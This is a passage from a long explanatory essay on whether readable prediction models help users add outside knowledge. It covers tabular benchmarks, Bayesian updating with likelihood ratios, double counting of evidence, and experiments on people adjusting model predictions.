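| Logistic regression, a simple weighted sum | 76.4% | 80.6% | 73.8% | 78.0% |

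The additive model came within two points of CatBoost in every comparison, which supports Rudin's argument against the complex models available when she wrote. But it was 1.4 to 5.1 points behind TabICLv2, a tabular foundation model. This kind of model is a large network, trained in advance, that predicts new cases from a table of past ones without further training.

Rankings on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 datasets, changed quickly over the same period. A neural network called RealMLP ranked first when *TabArena* (2025) introduced the benchmark, but by November 2026 it was 21st of 99 in the full ranking in *TabAbax* (2026). As in chess, the difference between two ratings predicts how often one method should beat the other. The explainable boosting machine, tuned for each dataset, has a rating of 1,220 and XGBoost, which also combines many trees, has 1,336, so the readable model should win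 on about a third of datasets. Against the top model, rated 1,957, it should win on about one in seventy. The ratings don't measure the size of each win, so the accuracy figures are a better guide to how much a user would lose by choosing the readable model.

Rule lists and scoring systems may lose more accuracy than additive models do. *Evidential Rule Learning for Interpretable Classification with Abstention* (2026) compares rule-based methods on 30 datasets and finds that modern ones have difficulty matching CART, a decision-tree method from 1984. A method that produces compact rule lists did considerably worse than the paper's own compact model. A scoring system is a weighted sum with extra restrictions on the weights, so the figures for logistic regression are a rough guide to its accuracy, although splitting a feature such as age into bands can recover some accuracy. *How Interpretable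 and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) also found that additive models that use very few features can miss patterns and treat rare groups unfairly.

How much accuracy is lost by choosing a readable model varies a good deal with the task. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison on 16 drug-research tasks in which readable models were only slightly less accurate. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), additive models fall behind when outcomes depend on combinations of several features, but remain competitive on small tables. Training time varies too. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets and found that those that search for the smallest model take much longer to train.

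Rudin has two replies to such comparisons. The first is that journals prefer papers that report large gains, which encourages researchers to tune their own method more carefully than its rivals, and Eisenberg and colleagues were introducing their own method. The second is that in real projects, people who can read a model find and correct faults in the data, as her team did with New York's electrical grid, and benchmarks cannot test this because they fix the data in advance.

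So her claim that there is no *necessary* trade-off still holds, and the re-arrest list is a good example. But it is no longer safe to assume that a readable model will match the best available one on data in tables. On the CC-18 datasets, the foundation model TabICLv2 was right in about 87 cases out of 100, and the additive model in about 84. To match TabICLv2 on its own, users of the additive model would have to correct about three more errors per hundred cases than they introduced.

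### Why not explain the accurate model instead?

Someone who wants the extra accuracy of a complex model could keep it and give users a post-hoc explanation. Rudin answers that an explanation cannot match the model in every case, because if it did, it could replace the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the user doesn't know which cases those are. A user who has a fact to add may therefore count it twice if the model used it but the explanation omits it, or wrongly leave it out if the explanation mentions it but the model did not use it.

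COMPAS has already caused a dispute of this sort. Journalists at ProPublica built a simple model of the scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after they accounted for age and criminal record. Their model assumed that the score changes linearly with age, but Rudin and colleagues found that it does not seem to. For every model of the scores that Rudin and colleagues built using race, they also found one without race that was almost as accurate. They concluded that COMPAS depends on race weakly at most after accounting for age and criminal record, but they could not confirm this without Northpointe's formula.

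The best reply is that a post-hoc explanation can be useful even if it is imperfect. Eisenberg and colleagues created four artificial tasks in which they knew which features determined each outcome, then checked how well different methods identified them. On a scale from 0 to 1, LIME, a common post-hoc method, scored between 0.52 and 0.96 when it explained TabICLv2, while the explainable boosting machine scored between 0.36 and 0.54. People can therefore learn more about what affects the outcome from an approximate account of a strong model than from an exact view of a weaker one. But before adding a fact, a user needs to know which features the model used, and the test did not measure whether LIME reported those correctly for TabICLv2.

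Researchers are also trying to make foundation models easier to inspect. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) presents a version in which each prediction is a weighted average of the outcomes of past cases. Its accuracy on 55 datasets was within 0.2% of the original model's. A user can see from the weights which past cases counted most, but not which facts made the model treat those cases as similar to the new one.

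Eisenberg and colleagues' own method gives each case a separate linear formula, and its accuracy is within 0.3 to 1.6 points of TabICLv2's. They warn that a feature with a weight of zero may still have influenced the prediction, because the foundation model selects the past cases that determine the formula. If the stroke patient's relative saw a zero next to "blood-thinning prescription", she could not be sure that the prediction had ignored the prescription, whereas she could be sure with the seven-line list.

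## How far a prediction should move when the user knows something more

Suppose the stroke patient's relative has read the seven-line list and is sure that the 23.8% doesn't account for his missed tablets. She still needs a new figure. Probability theory gives an exact rule for calculating it, but a model can supply only some of the inputs.

### The updating rule

Imagine 1,000 patients who match the third line of the list. About 238 will have a stroke within a year and 762 will not, so the odds of a stroke are 238/762, or 0.31. Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of those who have strokes miss their tablets, compared with 30% of those who don't. Among the patients who miss their tablets, about 143 will have a stroke and 229 will not, so the odds are 0.62 and the risk is 38.4%.

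The odds doubled because 60% is twice 30%. That factor of 2 is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common a fact is among people who have the outcome than among people who don't. The general rule is a form of Bayes' theorem:

$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{P(\text{fact}\mid\text{outcome},\,g)}{P(\text{fact}\mid\text{no outcome},\,g)}$$

Here $p$ is the model's risk, and $g$ is the group of people the model already treats alike, which means everyone on the same line of a rule list or everyone with the same total in a scoring system. In RiskSLIM, each point multiplies the odds by about 2.7, so a ratio of 2 equals about 0.7 of a point.

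The relative is unlikely to know a likelihood ratio. She is more likely to have heard that missing the tablets doubles the risk compared with taking them. But she can't double the 23.8%, because it is an average that already includes some patients who miss theirs. If 10% of the patients on the third line miss their tablets, the risk for someone who misses them is 43.3%, and if 90% do, it is 25.1%.

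The starting figure is uncertain too. With a ratio of 2, the list's interval of 19.5–28.4% becomes 32.6–44.2%. Uncertainty about the ratio can matter more, since a ratio of 1.2 gives 27.3% and a ratio of 4 gives 55.5%.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose a doctor tells the relative that, among people with atrial fibrillation in general, missed tablets are three times as common in those who go on to have a stroke. With a ratio of 3 she would reach 48.4%, which is ten points too high if the ratio on the third line is 2. Both ratios can be correct, as this invented example shows:

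| Patients | Missed tablets, among those who have a stroke | Missed tablets, among those who don't | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an earlier mini-stroke | 60% | 30% | 2 |
| Without one | 20% | 10% | 2 |
| Everyone | 36% | 12% | 3 |

The last row assumes that 40% of the patients who have strokes had an earlier mini-stroke, compared with 10% of the others. In this example, people who have had a mini-stroke are more likely to miss their tablets, perhaps because they have been careless with medicines for years, so missed tablets are partly a sign of an earlier mini-stroke. The man's place on the third line already accounts for his mini-stroke, so using a ratio of 3 would count part of it again.

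A general ratio can move a prediction in the wrong direction. If doctors mostly prescribe blood-thinning tablets to patients they consider at high risk, patients who are prescribed them may have more strokes than other patients overall, but fewer than equally ill patients who are not.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how much separate evidence can add. A disease affects 0.1% of people. A doctor and an AI system each flag 70% of those who have it and 1% of those who don't, so each flag has a likelihood ratio of 70. One flag raises the probability of disease to 6.5%, and a second, independent flag raises it to 83.1%. But if the two always agreed because they read the same X-ray in the same way, the second flag would leave the probability at 6.5%.

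Correlation neglect means treating overlapping evidence as independent. In Amin and colleagues' mathematical model, a person and an AI system each draw pieces of evidence from a common pool, and the overlap is the share of the AI system's evidence that the person already has. A person who combines the two sources correctly is, on average, never less accurate with the AI system than without it. Someone who neglects the overlap still benefits if it is below one half, but above one half, a weak AI system makes that person less accurate.

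For instance, suppose a person's evidence about a case is as informative as what she knew beforehand, the AI system's evidence is half as informative, and she already has three quarters of it. By the model's formulas, her average squared error is 0.50 without the AI system and 0.49 if she combines the two correctly. If she treats everything from the AI system as new, her error rises to 0.52.

The same researchers extended the analysis to yes-or-no questions in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026). They express the person's evidence and the AI system's evidence as log odds, weight each, and add them. If the person and the AI system are equally capable and their overlap is $\lambda$, the correct weight for each is $1/(1+\lambda)$. Suppose that two outcomes were equally likely at first, and that the person's evidence and the AI system's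 evidence, each taken alone, now put the probability of one of them at 80%. The combined probability should be 94% with no overlap, 86% when half the evidence overlaps and 80% when all of it does.

People can also give a model too little weight. Kong and colleagues analysed how 315 online workers answered multiple-choice questions with help from one of two language models released in 2024. The workers gave the AI system's evidence only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. They did not completely ignore the overlap between their own evidence and the system's, but the overlap was too small to show much about how well they allowed for it. Giving a model too little weight can help someone who double-counts, because it reduces the effect of the evidence she counts twice.

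The relative can see from the list that the 23.8% already takes his mini-stroke into account, but not that patients who miss their tablets are more likely to have had one. So she has no warning that a ratio of 3 is too high.

### What a displayed risk adds

A model that gives a risk, rather than only a yes or a no, lets the user see how strong an outside fact would have to be to change a decision. This table applies the updating rule to four lines of the stroke list, for a user who would act differently if the risk passed 50%:

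| Model's risk | Risk after a fact with a ratio of 2 | Ratio needed to pass 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 4.6% | 8.8% | 20.7 |
| 8.7% | 16.0% | 10.5 |
| 23.8% | 38.4% | 3.2 |
| 47.8% | 64.7% | 1.09 |

If a patient's predicted risk of stroke is 47.8%, almost any fact that points towards a stroke is enough to raise it above 50%. If the predicted risk is 4.6%, the fact has to be more than 20 times as common among people who have strokes as among people who don't. Few facts are that informative, so a relative who felt that her information must take a patient from 4.6% to over 50% would probably be wrong. Meehl's broken leg is a rare example of a fact strong enough to overturn almost any prediction.

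If the list gave only a yes or no, with a cut-off of 50%, all four patients would get the same "no". The three-rule list for re-arrest has this weakness.

However, unreadable models such as random forests and neural networks can also display a risk, and their estimates may be more accurate, so the readable model has no advantage for this part of the calculation.

### Recorded facts that a short list leaves unused

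Users also have to adjust more when the list is short. Everyone on the third line gets 23.8% whatever their age, although the insurance records included age and a more complex model could have made full use of it. The relative therefore has to adjust for the man's age herself, as well as for the tablets.

Each extra fact needs its own ratio, but two facts may provide some of the same evidence. Suppose the man is 80, and that being about 80 has a ratio of 1.5 among patients on the third line. Multiplying this by the ratio of 2 for the tablets gives a combined ratio of 3 and a risk of 48.4%. That risk is correct only if older patients are no more likely than younger ones to miss their tablets, both among patients who have strokes and among those who don't. If older patients are more likely to miss them, she may count some of the same evidence twice, even though both ratios are correct for the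 third line.

If a complex model had age among its inputs, she wouldn't normally need to adjust for it, but she couldn't easily tell whether or how much the model had used it for this patient. The short list makes it clearer what is missing but leaves more for her to add, and each addition could make the prediction worse.

### What the user must know

A fully correct adjustment requires all of the following:

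| What the user must know | Can the model display it? |
|---|---|
| The model's risk for this case | Yes, even if the model is unreadable |
| Which people the model treats alike | Yes for a rule list, less clearly for a scoring system |
| Whether the prediction already uses the fact | Yes, if the model is readable |
| The fact's likelihood ratio among the people the model treats alike | No, although developers could calculate it from the data if the fact was recorded |
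| Whether the fact overlaps with others the user is adding | No, with the same exception |
| Whether the model's risk is accurate for people like this one | Partly, through intervals and test results |
| Whether the fact is true | No |

Readability affects the second and third items most. The likelihood ratio is task knowledge, so Chen and colleagues' objection applies to it most directly. Amin and colleagues describe a similar requirement for combining a person's judgement with an AI system's. It includes knowing how reliable each is, when they tend to agree, and when each is more likely to be right. They conclude that people in most real settings know far less than this.

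A user can improve a prediction without knowing everything in the table, as long as she knows the direction of the change and a safe minimum for the ratio. If the relative is sure only that the ratio on the third line is at least 1.5, she can raise the risk to 31.9%. Provided that 23.8% was accurate for that line, this brings her closer to the true figure whether the ratio is 1.5, 2 or 4. But the minimum must hold for patients who have already had a mini-stroke, and a figure she has heard about patients in general may not hold for them.

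*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) studies a similar form of caution for people who don't know how good a model is. The decision-maker starts with her own estimate. She knows how accurate she is and how her estimates relate to the model's, but she knows only that the model has at least some minimum connection with the truth. She moves her estimate a small distance towards the part of the model's prediction that she couldn't have worked out from her own estimate. If her errors and the model's are unrelated, or tend to go in opposite directions, she can choose a distance that is certain to improve her accuracy on average.

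If the person's and the model's errors tend to go in the same direction, the guarantee is much harder to get, because the model must be more accurate, or the person's own estimate worse, in proportion to how closely the errors are related. Byun and Wilder compared forecasts by people and language models and found that their errors tended to go in the same direction. Telling the language models to concentrate on factors that others might have missed reduced this tendency but didn't consistently remove it. Someone who knew exactly how the model's predictions related to the truth could benefit from almost any new information in them, so the difficulty comes from the person's uncertainty about the model.

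### What an explanation can be worth

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, ask how much an explanation could improve decisions. They first consider an ideal user who has all the model's features and its prediction, and knows how these relate to the true outcome. They prove that an explanation can't improve this user's decisions, because it is calculated from the features and the prediction and so adds no information about the outcome. The same reasoning applies to the rule that a patient matches in a readable rule list.

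An explanation can help with some of the ways real users fall short of this ideal. If the relative hasn't seen the man's medical record, she learns from his place on the third line that it contains a mini-stroke but no cerebrovascular disorder. Other users have all the facts but can't work out what they imply, and an explanation may make that easier. Guo and colleagues note that information with no direct bearing on the outcome, such as a warning that the model is unreliable, can be especially useful if it leads people to use their private knowledge better.

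They define three values for an explanation:

- The *theoretic value* is the most that anyone could gain from the available facts, compared with knowing only how common each outcome is.
- The *human-complementary value* is the part of that gain which people's unaided decisions don't already capture.
- The *behavioural value* is the change in real people's results when they receive the explanation, which researchers measure in an experiment.

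In one example, a biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and doing nothing scores 0.5. Perfect use of data from hospital records and chest X-rays would raise the average score by about 0.12, or roughly a quarter. Four common kinds of explanation contained much less information on their own, so a decision-maker would have to get most of the improvement from the records and X-rays themselves.

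Researchers can also use the framework to test whether people know something relevant that the model's features don't contain. They calculate how well an ideal user could do with the features alone, and again with the features plus people's unaided decisions. If the second result is better, those people must have such knowledge. Developers could run this test before building anything to help users adjust predictions.

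Guo and colleagues reanalysed two earlier experiments, from 2019 and 2021. In the first, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Highlighting the words that mattered most to the model raised their accuracy by 10 points, but highlighting random words raised it by 7, so most of the benefit may not have come from information about the model. In the second, people judged whether product reviews were positive, and no explanation raised accuracy by more than about one point. The reanalysis suggests this was because the explanations contained almost no useful information that people's own judgements had not already captured.

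### Choosing which facts to show

An algorithm could instead pick out a few facts about the case and leave the prediction to the user. In *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, Guo and Spiess (2026) compare a naive user, who takes each fact at face value, with a sophisticated user, who also considers why the algorithm chose that fact over the others.

The difference matters because a true fact can mislead a naive user. Suppose a case has two yes-or-no features that are never both "yes", and the other three combinations are equally likely. Before seeing anything, the user gives each feature a one-third chance of being "yes". If both are "no", the total squared error is 2/9. When the algorithm reveals that the first is "no", the naive user raises the chance for the second to one half, and the error rises to 1/4. A sophisticated user who knows that the algorithm always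 reveals a "yes" when there is one would correctly conclude that both are "no".

Someone is naive in the same way if they read the third line of the stroke list and forget that the man matched neither of the first two.

Guo and Spiess tested highlighting in a simulation with survey data on 1,521 homes around Minneapolis. Simulated naive buyers estimated each home's price and other characteristics from the facts they received. Relative to an error of 1 with no facts, their error was 0.385 with the same ten facts for every home, 0.236 with all 43 facts, and 0.160 with ten facts chosen separately for each home. The last result overstates what a real system could do, because the algorithm chose the facts that brought the buyer's estimates closest to the true values, including the price. A real system would have to use a predicted price.

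Their analysis also shows that outside information never increases a sophisticated user's average squared error, whichever facts the algorithm displays. Designers who don't know what their users know can therefore plan for someone who knows nothing extra, and be sure that better-informed users will do at least as well. The proof doesn't work for naive users, who take the displayed facts at face value, so designers have no such assurance for them.

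### Writing a user's knowledge into the model

Double counting can also happen when developers collect people's knowledge to improve a model. If people see the model's estimates before answering, their answers partly repeat what the model learned from its training data. A system that treats the answers as new evidence then counts the training data twice.

Daee, Peltola and colleagues (2017), in *User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction*, correct for this by applying the updating rule in reverse. They assume that the user started with the probability on the screen and combined it correctly with her own knowledge. Dividing the odds in her answer by the odds she saw then gives the likelihood ratio of that knowledge. If the stroke patient's relative saw 23.8% and answered 38.4%, the inferred ratio would be 2.

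The study tested the method on a model that predicted star ratings from the words in Amazon reviews of kitchen products. The model had only 500 reviews to learn from and 824 possible keywords. Participants, who were university students and researchers, used sliders to give the probability that each of 70 keywords was relevant to the rating. For 22 of the participants, each slider started at the model's estimate.

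For the keyword "best", the model's estimate was 89% and the average answer was 90%. Treating that answer as independent evidence would raise the probability to 98.6%, although the participants had added almost nothing. The method instead infers a ratio of 1.1, which gives 90%. The correction can also make an answer count for more. For "recommend", the model's estimate was 16% and the average answer was 74%. Treating that answer as independent evidence would raise the probability only to 35%. The method infers a ratio of about 15, which raises it to the participants' 74%.

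The model's average squared error on new reviews was 1.835 without any answers from participants. Using their answers directly reduced it to 1.744, and using corrected answers reduced it to 1.705. The correction improved the predictions for all 22 participants, although ten said they hadn't paid much attention to the model's estimates.

The participants had useful knowledge to contribute because most people know which words are relevant in a product review. The method also depends on people combining their knowledge with the displayed figure correctly. Daee and colleagues acknowledge that people may stay too close to the number they see first. If the relative believed the ratio was 2 but moved only from 23.8% to 30%, the method would infer a ratio of about 1.4 and pass only part of her knowledge to the model.

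## Studies of people who know things the model does not

To improve a prediction with outside information, a person must have a relevant fact, realise that the prediction leaves it out, and give it about the right weight. When people in an experiment beat a model, the improvement could have come from any of these, so it matters what the researchers varied and held constant.

Many experiments can't show whether lay users can combine their own knowledge with a model's predictions. *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making* (Rastogi, Liu and colleagues, 2022) lists access to different information as one reason a person and a model might do better together than either does alone. They point out that some experiments rule out this difference by design. Others ask untrained online workers to do tasks that need expertise, so there is no reason to expect the workers to add anything.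 Poor results from such experiments are weak evidence about the stroke patient's relative, because her only advantage over the list is what she knows about his tablets.

### Photographs of houses

The simplest test is to give some people an extra fact and see whether they adjust predictions better than people without it. Hemmer, Vössing and colleagues (2022) did this with house prices in southern California in *On the Effect of Information Asymmetry in Human-AI Teams*. Their model estimated each price from the street, city, floor area and numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. It was a random forest, so nobody could read its calculation, and it did not use photographs.

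The researchers analysed results from 101 online participants, who each priced 15 houses. For each house, they first gave their own estimate. They then saw the model's prediction, with a range to indicate its uncertainty, and adjusted it as well as they could. Of the participants, 53 saw only the facts that the model used, and 48 also saw a photograph of the house. The instructions stressed to both groups that the model had not used the photographs. These were the average errors:

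| | Without photographs | With photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | $251,282 | $200,510 |
| Person adjusting the model's prediction | $160,095 | $148,009 |
| Model alone | $163,080 | $163,080 |

People who had photographs and the model's prediction were about 9% more accurate than the model, and far more accurate than people working alone, so they achieved complementary performance. People without photographs beat the model by only $2,985, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

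The photographs were the only difference between the groups, so the extra gain came from the information in them. All participants knew that the model lacked the photographs, so the experiment can't show how much knowing this helped.

The study also does not show how well people weighed what they saw in the photographs. The photographs reduced the average error by $50,772 when people worked alone, but by only $12,086 when they also had the model's prediction. Some of that difference is expected, because a photograph partly shows things the model already used, such as the size of the house. But people may also have counted the size twice, or stayed too close to the model's price. Hemmer and colleagues suggest that showing people which features affect the model's prediction could help them check whether the prediction already accounts for something they notice.

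The result suggests that lay users can combine their own knowledge with a model's predictions, but it doesn't show that interpretable models help them do so, because these participants improved on a model they couldn't interpret. Their task was also easier than the relative's, since most people have some idea of how a house's appearance affects its price.

### Telling people what the model leaves out

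In *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables*, Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2023) gave all participants the same extra facts and varied whether participants knew that the model lacked them. The 664 participants, all adults in the United States, estimated the prices of houses in Ames, Iowa, without knowing the town. They saw eight facts about each house and the model's predicted price.

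The model used only five of the eight facts about each house. The researchers withheld the rating of the house's materials and finish, the number of full bathrooms and the type of heating, which reduced the model's accuracy from 80.6% to 69.8%. They also chose the houses so that the missing facts would raise the model's price for half of them and lower it for the other half. Otherwise, participants might have succeeded by always going above the model's price.

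All participants practised on 12 houses and learned the true price after each one. They then priced another 12 without feedback, and the main results come from this second set. One group received no notice about the facts the model lacked. Another received a notice at the start that listed them. The last group received the same notice and also saw those facts highlighted for every house, with a reminder that the model did not have them.

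| Group | How much closer than the model people came, on average |
|---|---|
| No notice | $17,466 |
| Notice at the start | $15,560 |
| Notice at the start and reminders | $20,226 |

Across the three groups, people came $17,841 closer to the true price than the model did. Neither kind of notice had a statistically significant effect on accuracy overall.

People who received no notice could still do well because they had learned during practice where the model went wrong. One reported going above the model's price when the ratings were above 6, and below it otherwise. In comments after the task, 80% of all participants mentioned using at least one of the missing facts. Bathrooms came up in 62% of the comments and the quality of materials in 51%, but heating in only 4%.

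So the gain probably came from having the facts and learning, through feedback, how much weight to give them. The researchers detected little added benefit from knowing that the model lacked them. Nobody has given the stroke patient's relative that practice by showing her 12 similar patients and telling her which of them had strokes. Holstein and colleagues think notices might help more when people get no immediate feedback or have to look through hundreds of facts instead of eight.

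The reminders did change how people reached their estimates. The researchers fitted an equation that predicted each person's estimate from the model's price and the three missing facts. With reminders, the equation's average squared error fell by almost half, so people were basing their estimates more closely on those four things. The whole change came from the 172 participants who had spent a lot of time looking at homes for sale.

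Without reminders, these more experienced people seem to have relied more on their own judgment of all the facts, including those the model had already used. One participant who had received only the early notice ignored the model completely because they knew it lacked some information. With reminders, more of them seem to have started from the model's predicted price and adjusted it. One assumed that the model treated the missing facts as average, and moved the price up or down accordingly.

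That participant's method is nearly right. When a model lacks a fact about a house, its predicted price is an average over houses that differ in that fact, just as the 23.8% is an average over patients who do and don't take their tablets. But the comparison has to be with similar houses. One house in the study was built in 2004, had a rating of 8 for materials and finish, and had a predicted price of $197,859. Suppose each rating point adds $15,000 to the price of otherwise similar houses, and the average rating is 6 for all houses but 7 for those as new as this one. The correct adjustment is then to add $15,000, for the one point above 7. Someone who compared the house with all houses would add $30,000, counting part of the value of its newness twice.

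The type of heating was a test for this kind of double counting. Heating type alone is a good guide to price, but adding it to the model improves accuracy by only 0.8 points because the other facts already contain most of the same information. People could have been misled into adjusting for it. Holstein and colleagues found no sign that they did in the final 12 houses, but the test was weak because 10 of the 12 practice houses had the same type of heating. A notice about a missing fact can still draw attention to one that isn't worth using. During practice, less experienced people who had received notices tried to use the heating type, and presumably stopped once the feedback showed that it didn't help.

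On its own, the early notice led less experienced participants to make slightly larger errors than similar people who received no notice, and the difference was statistically significant. Their estimates were higher overall, but they did not use the missing facts noticeably more. The researchers suspect that the notice made them trust the model less without helping them use it better. People who also received reminders of the specific facts did not have this problem. This matters for the argument that readable models help lay users, because a user who learns only that a model is incomplete may make its predictions worse.

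Participants saw only the model's prices and, in two of the groups, the names of the missing facts. They did not see the formula, though it was a linear regression with five features and would have fit on the screen. The experiment therefore tested whether it helps to know what a model leaves out, not whether it helps to see how the model works. Everyone also saw the model's price before giving an estimate, so there were no unaided estimates for comparison. People with all eight facts might have done just as well without the model, so the result doesn't establish complementary performance.

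### Giving the model the same weight every time

People with useful private information can also depart from the model in the wrong cases. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong studied one form of this mistake in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, which appeared online in March 2025. They proposed that people tend to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using about the same weights every time, whether or not they know something the algorithm doesn't use. They call this naive advice weighting.

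For example, suppose an algorithm predicts that a shop will sell 100 units of each of two products, and the manager guesses 140 for both. She knows that the shop is about to promote one of them, which the algorithm doesn't take into account. The promoted product will sell 140. She has no extra information about the other, which will sell 100. If she always goes halfway between the algorithm's prediction and her own guess, she predicts 120 for both and is wrong by 20 each time. She should have used her own guess for the promoted product and the algorithm's prediction for the other.

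In the first experiment, online participants predicted demand for 20 products with the help of an algorithm's predictions. They tended to average the algorithm's predictions with their own using constant weights, which increased their prediction error by 20–61%. In a second experiment, showing people which features the algorithm used reduced the error by 25%, even when the algorithm was a black box. A third experiment encouraged people to stop averaging and to use only their private information to decide how far to depart from the algorithm's prediction. This reduced the error by 34%.

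The second experiment is good evidence for one premise of Rudin's argument, that it helps to know what a prediction leaves out. But it also supports the reply that people may not need a readable model for this, because a list of the model's features was enough. The third experiment shows that people can gain from changing how they weigh the information they already have.

Holstein and colleagues found no such benefit from telling people what the model lacked, possibly because their task was different. Their participants had the same three extra facts about every house, so they could use one rule throughout, such as adding money for a high rating. In the demand task, private information was valuable only in some cases, so people had to decide when to depart from the algorithm as well as how far. Knowing which features the algorithm uses helps with that decision. The relative faces a similar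 decision if she has relevant knowledge about some things and only guesses about others.

*Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) compared three forecasting tools that differed in how much they showed of the parts that made up a forecast. Seeing the parts reduced both the amount of harmful adjustment and how much it varied, but harmful adjustment was highest when people could adjust the parts themselves. Some responses suggested that the detail could overwhelm people without training, and people were most satisfied with the tool that showed none of the parts. This suggests that letting lay users see a calculation is safer than letting them change it. However, the study measured harmful adjustment of any kind, so it doesn't show whether people who knew a real outside fact made better use of it.

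Developers could also design explanations around what people don't already know. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) presents explanations that highlight the features that give a model information missing from people's own judgements. These might help someone decide when to follow a model, but the relative needs to learn where her own information adds to the model's.

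### Professionals with outside information

Professionals usually know their subject well and often have facts that a model lacks. If task knowledge were enough to combine those facts with the model's predictions, professionals should do it well.

In the United States, some child-protection hotline workers use a risk score to help decide whether to investigate a report of maltreatment. The score is based on administrative records about the family, so it leaves out what the caller tells the worker. In 2020, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova examined decisions that workers had made when some of the scores were wrong. According to a summary by Holstein and colleagues, the workers did not follow the tool indiscriminately, and using other sources of information made them more likely to investigate cases that needed it.

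These workers had the outside facts and knew the subject, but many did not know the model well. Kawakami and colleagues interviewed hotline workers for a 2022 study. According to Holstein and colleagues, the workers were unsure what information the tool had and wanted its interface to make this clearer. They also differed considerably in whether they realised the tool did not use the content of the call. A worker who believed it did might reasonably leave an alarming detail from the call out of her own judgement to avoid counting it twice.

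A readable model, or even a list of features, would remove that doubt, but neither study tested whether removing it improves decisions. The evidence that workers corrected some errors comes from past decisions and field observations, where researchers cannot separate the effect of having heard the call from the effects of experience or training.

Teachers also use outside information in this way. In earlier field studies that Holstein and colleagues describe, teachers compared what an AI system reported about their students with the students' body language and what the students said they found difficult. This often led the teachers to reinterpret the system's recommendation or decide that it did not apply. The studies show that teachers look for such information, but not that their final judgements were more accurate.

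*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reports a more controlled experiment, which varied the information professional radiologists received. On average, their performance improved when they received contextual information that the AI system lacked, such as the patient's history, but not when they received the AI system's predictions.

Having the fact helped the radiologists, but they had difficulty combining it with the prediction. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes the original summary of the research, which identifies two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI system's information too little weight compared with their own, and they did not allow for the overlap between the two. The second mistake is the correlation neglect that Amin and colleagues analysed mathematically. The researchers concluded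 that, unless radiologists could correct these mistakes, it would usually be best to give each case either to a radiologist or to the AI system, and rarely to both.

This complicates Chen and colleagues' objection that people need task knowledge to benefit from explanations. Radiologists have far more task knowledge than any lay user, yet on average they didn't benefit from the predictions. Task knowledge may be necessary, but people also need to know how the model's evidence relates to their own.

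In a later study, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) had people check facts with help from an AI system. Participants gave its predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident about their own information, and less because they lacked confidence in the system. The best policy was to automate the cases in which the system's prediction was confident and give people the uncertain cases along with the prediction. Showing people the prediction in those cases was barely better than leaving them to decide unaided.

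Reading a model would not correct this kind of overconfidence. If the relative is too sure that missed tablets cause strokes, or that the man has been missing them, she could not discover that from the list.

Judges who override risk scores face the same problem, but their decisions are harder to assess because if a judge keeps a defendant in custody, nobody learns whether he would have committed an offence if released. In a 2023 working paper on bail decisions, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang developed a method that accounts for these missing outcomes. They found that when judges overrode the algorithm, 90% of them did worse than it and 10% did better. Most judges' overrides were no better than random ones.

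Every judge in such a system can learn things about a defendant that the score leaves out, so access to outside facts can't explain why only a few judges did well. The researchers' evidence on why they did is only suggestive, but it indicates that the better judges made more use of relevant private information and were less likely to overreact to very striking events. That fits Dawes, Faust and Meehl's complaint that experts see too many "broken legs".

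Overrides can also affect demographic groups differently. Holstein and colleagues cite criminal justice research in which people's selective use of algorithms may have widened disparities between groups, and child protection research in which workers' discretion may have narrowed them. Average accuracy may therefore not show who benefits from an override.

### Learning to work with a model

The house-price study by Holstein and colleagues suggests that practice can make up for some of the knowledge people lack. Many participants needed to see only twelve houses with their true prices to learn which missing facts mattered. But judges often don't learn what would have happened if they had decided differently, and a stroke patient's relative sees only one patient's outcome.

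Even with feedback, learning can be slow. In *A Bandit Model for Human-Machine Decision Making with Private Information and Opacity*, Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) analyse a program that repeatedly advises a person. In each round, the program makes a recommendation, the person combines it with private information and chooses an action, and both see the result. They measure regret, which is how much worse the total results are than they would have been under the best available pair of decision rules, one for the program and one for the person.

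Suppose there are $T$ rounds, $K$ possible actions, $N_1$ rules that the program could follow and $N_2$ that the person could follow. If the two share all their information and each side's possible rules are open to the other, they can keep the expected regret down to

$$\sqrt{2TK\ln(N_1N_2)}$$

If the person has private information, the regret can be at least proportional to $\sqrt{TN_1}$ in the worst case. This is much larger than the regret without private information when the program has many possible rules. If the person has only one rule, going from 100 to 10,000 rules for the program multiplies the figure without private information by about 1.4 and the figure with it by 10.

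One result can normally provide evidence about many rules at once. If a program recommends surgery and the doctor operates, the result is evidence about every rule that would have led to the operation. But if the doctor's choice also depends on a family history that the program doesn't have, the program can't infer what she would have done after a different recommendation, so in the worst case it has to try each rule separately.

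Opacity, here meaning that neither side has access to the other's possible rules, leads to the same worst-case result. Bordt and von Luxburg prove the two results separately, so private information can make learning slow even without opacity. A perfectly readable model would remove the opacity but not the difficulty caused by private information.

These are worst cases, and the researchers show that learning can be much faster under some conditions, such as when the program and the person can each learn to act well independently. Learning to use the stroke list should also be easier because the list is fixed, whereas their program changes its advice as it learns. The relative would still need outcomes from many patients to learn from.

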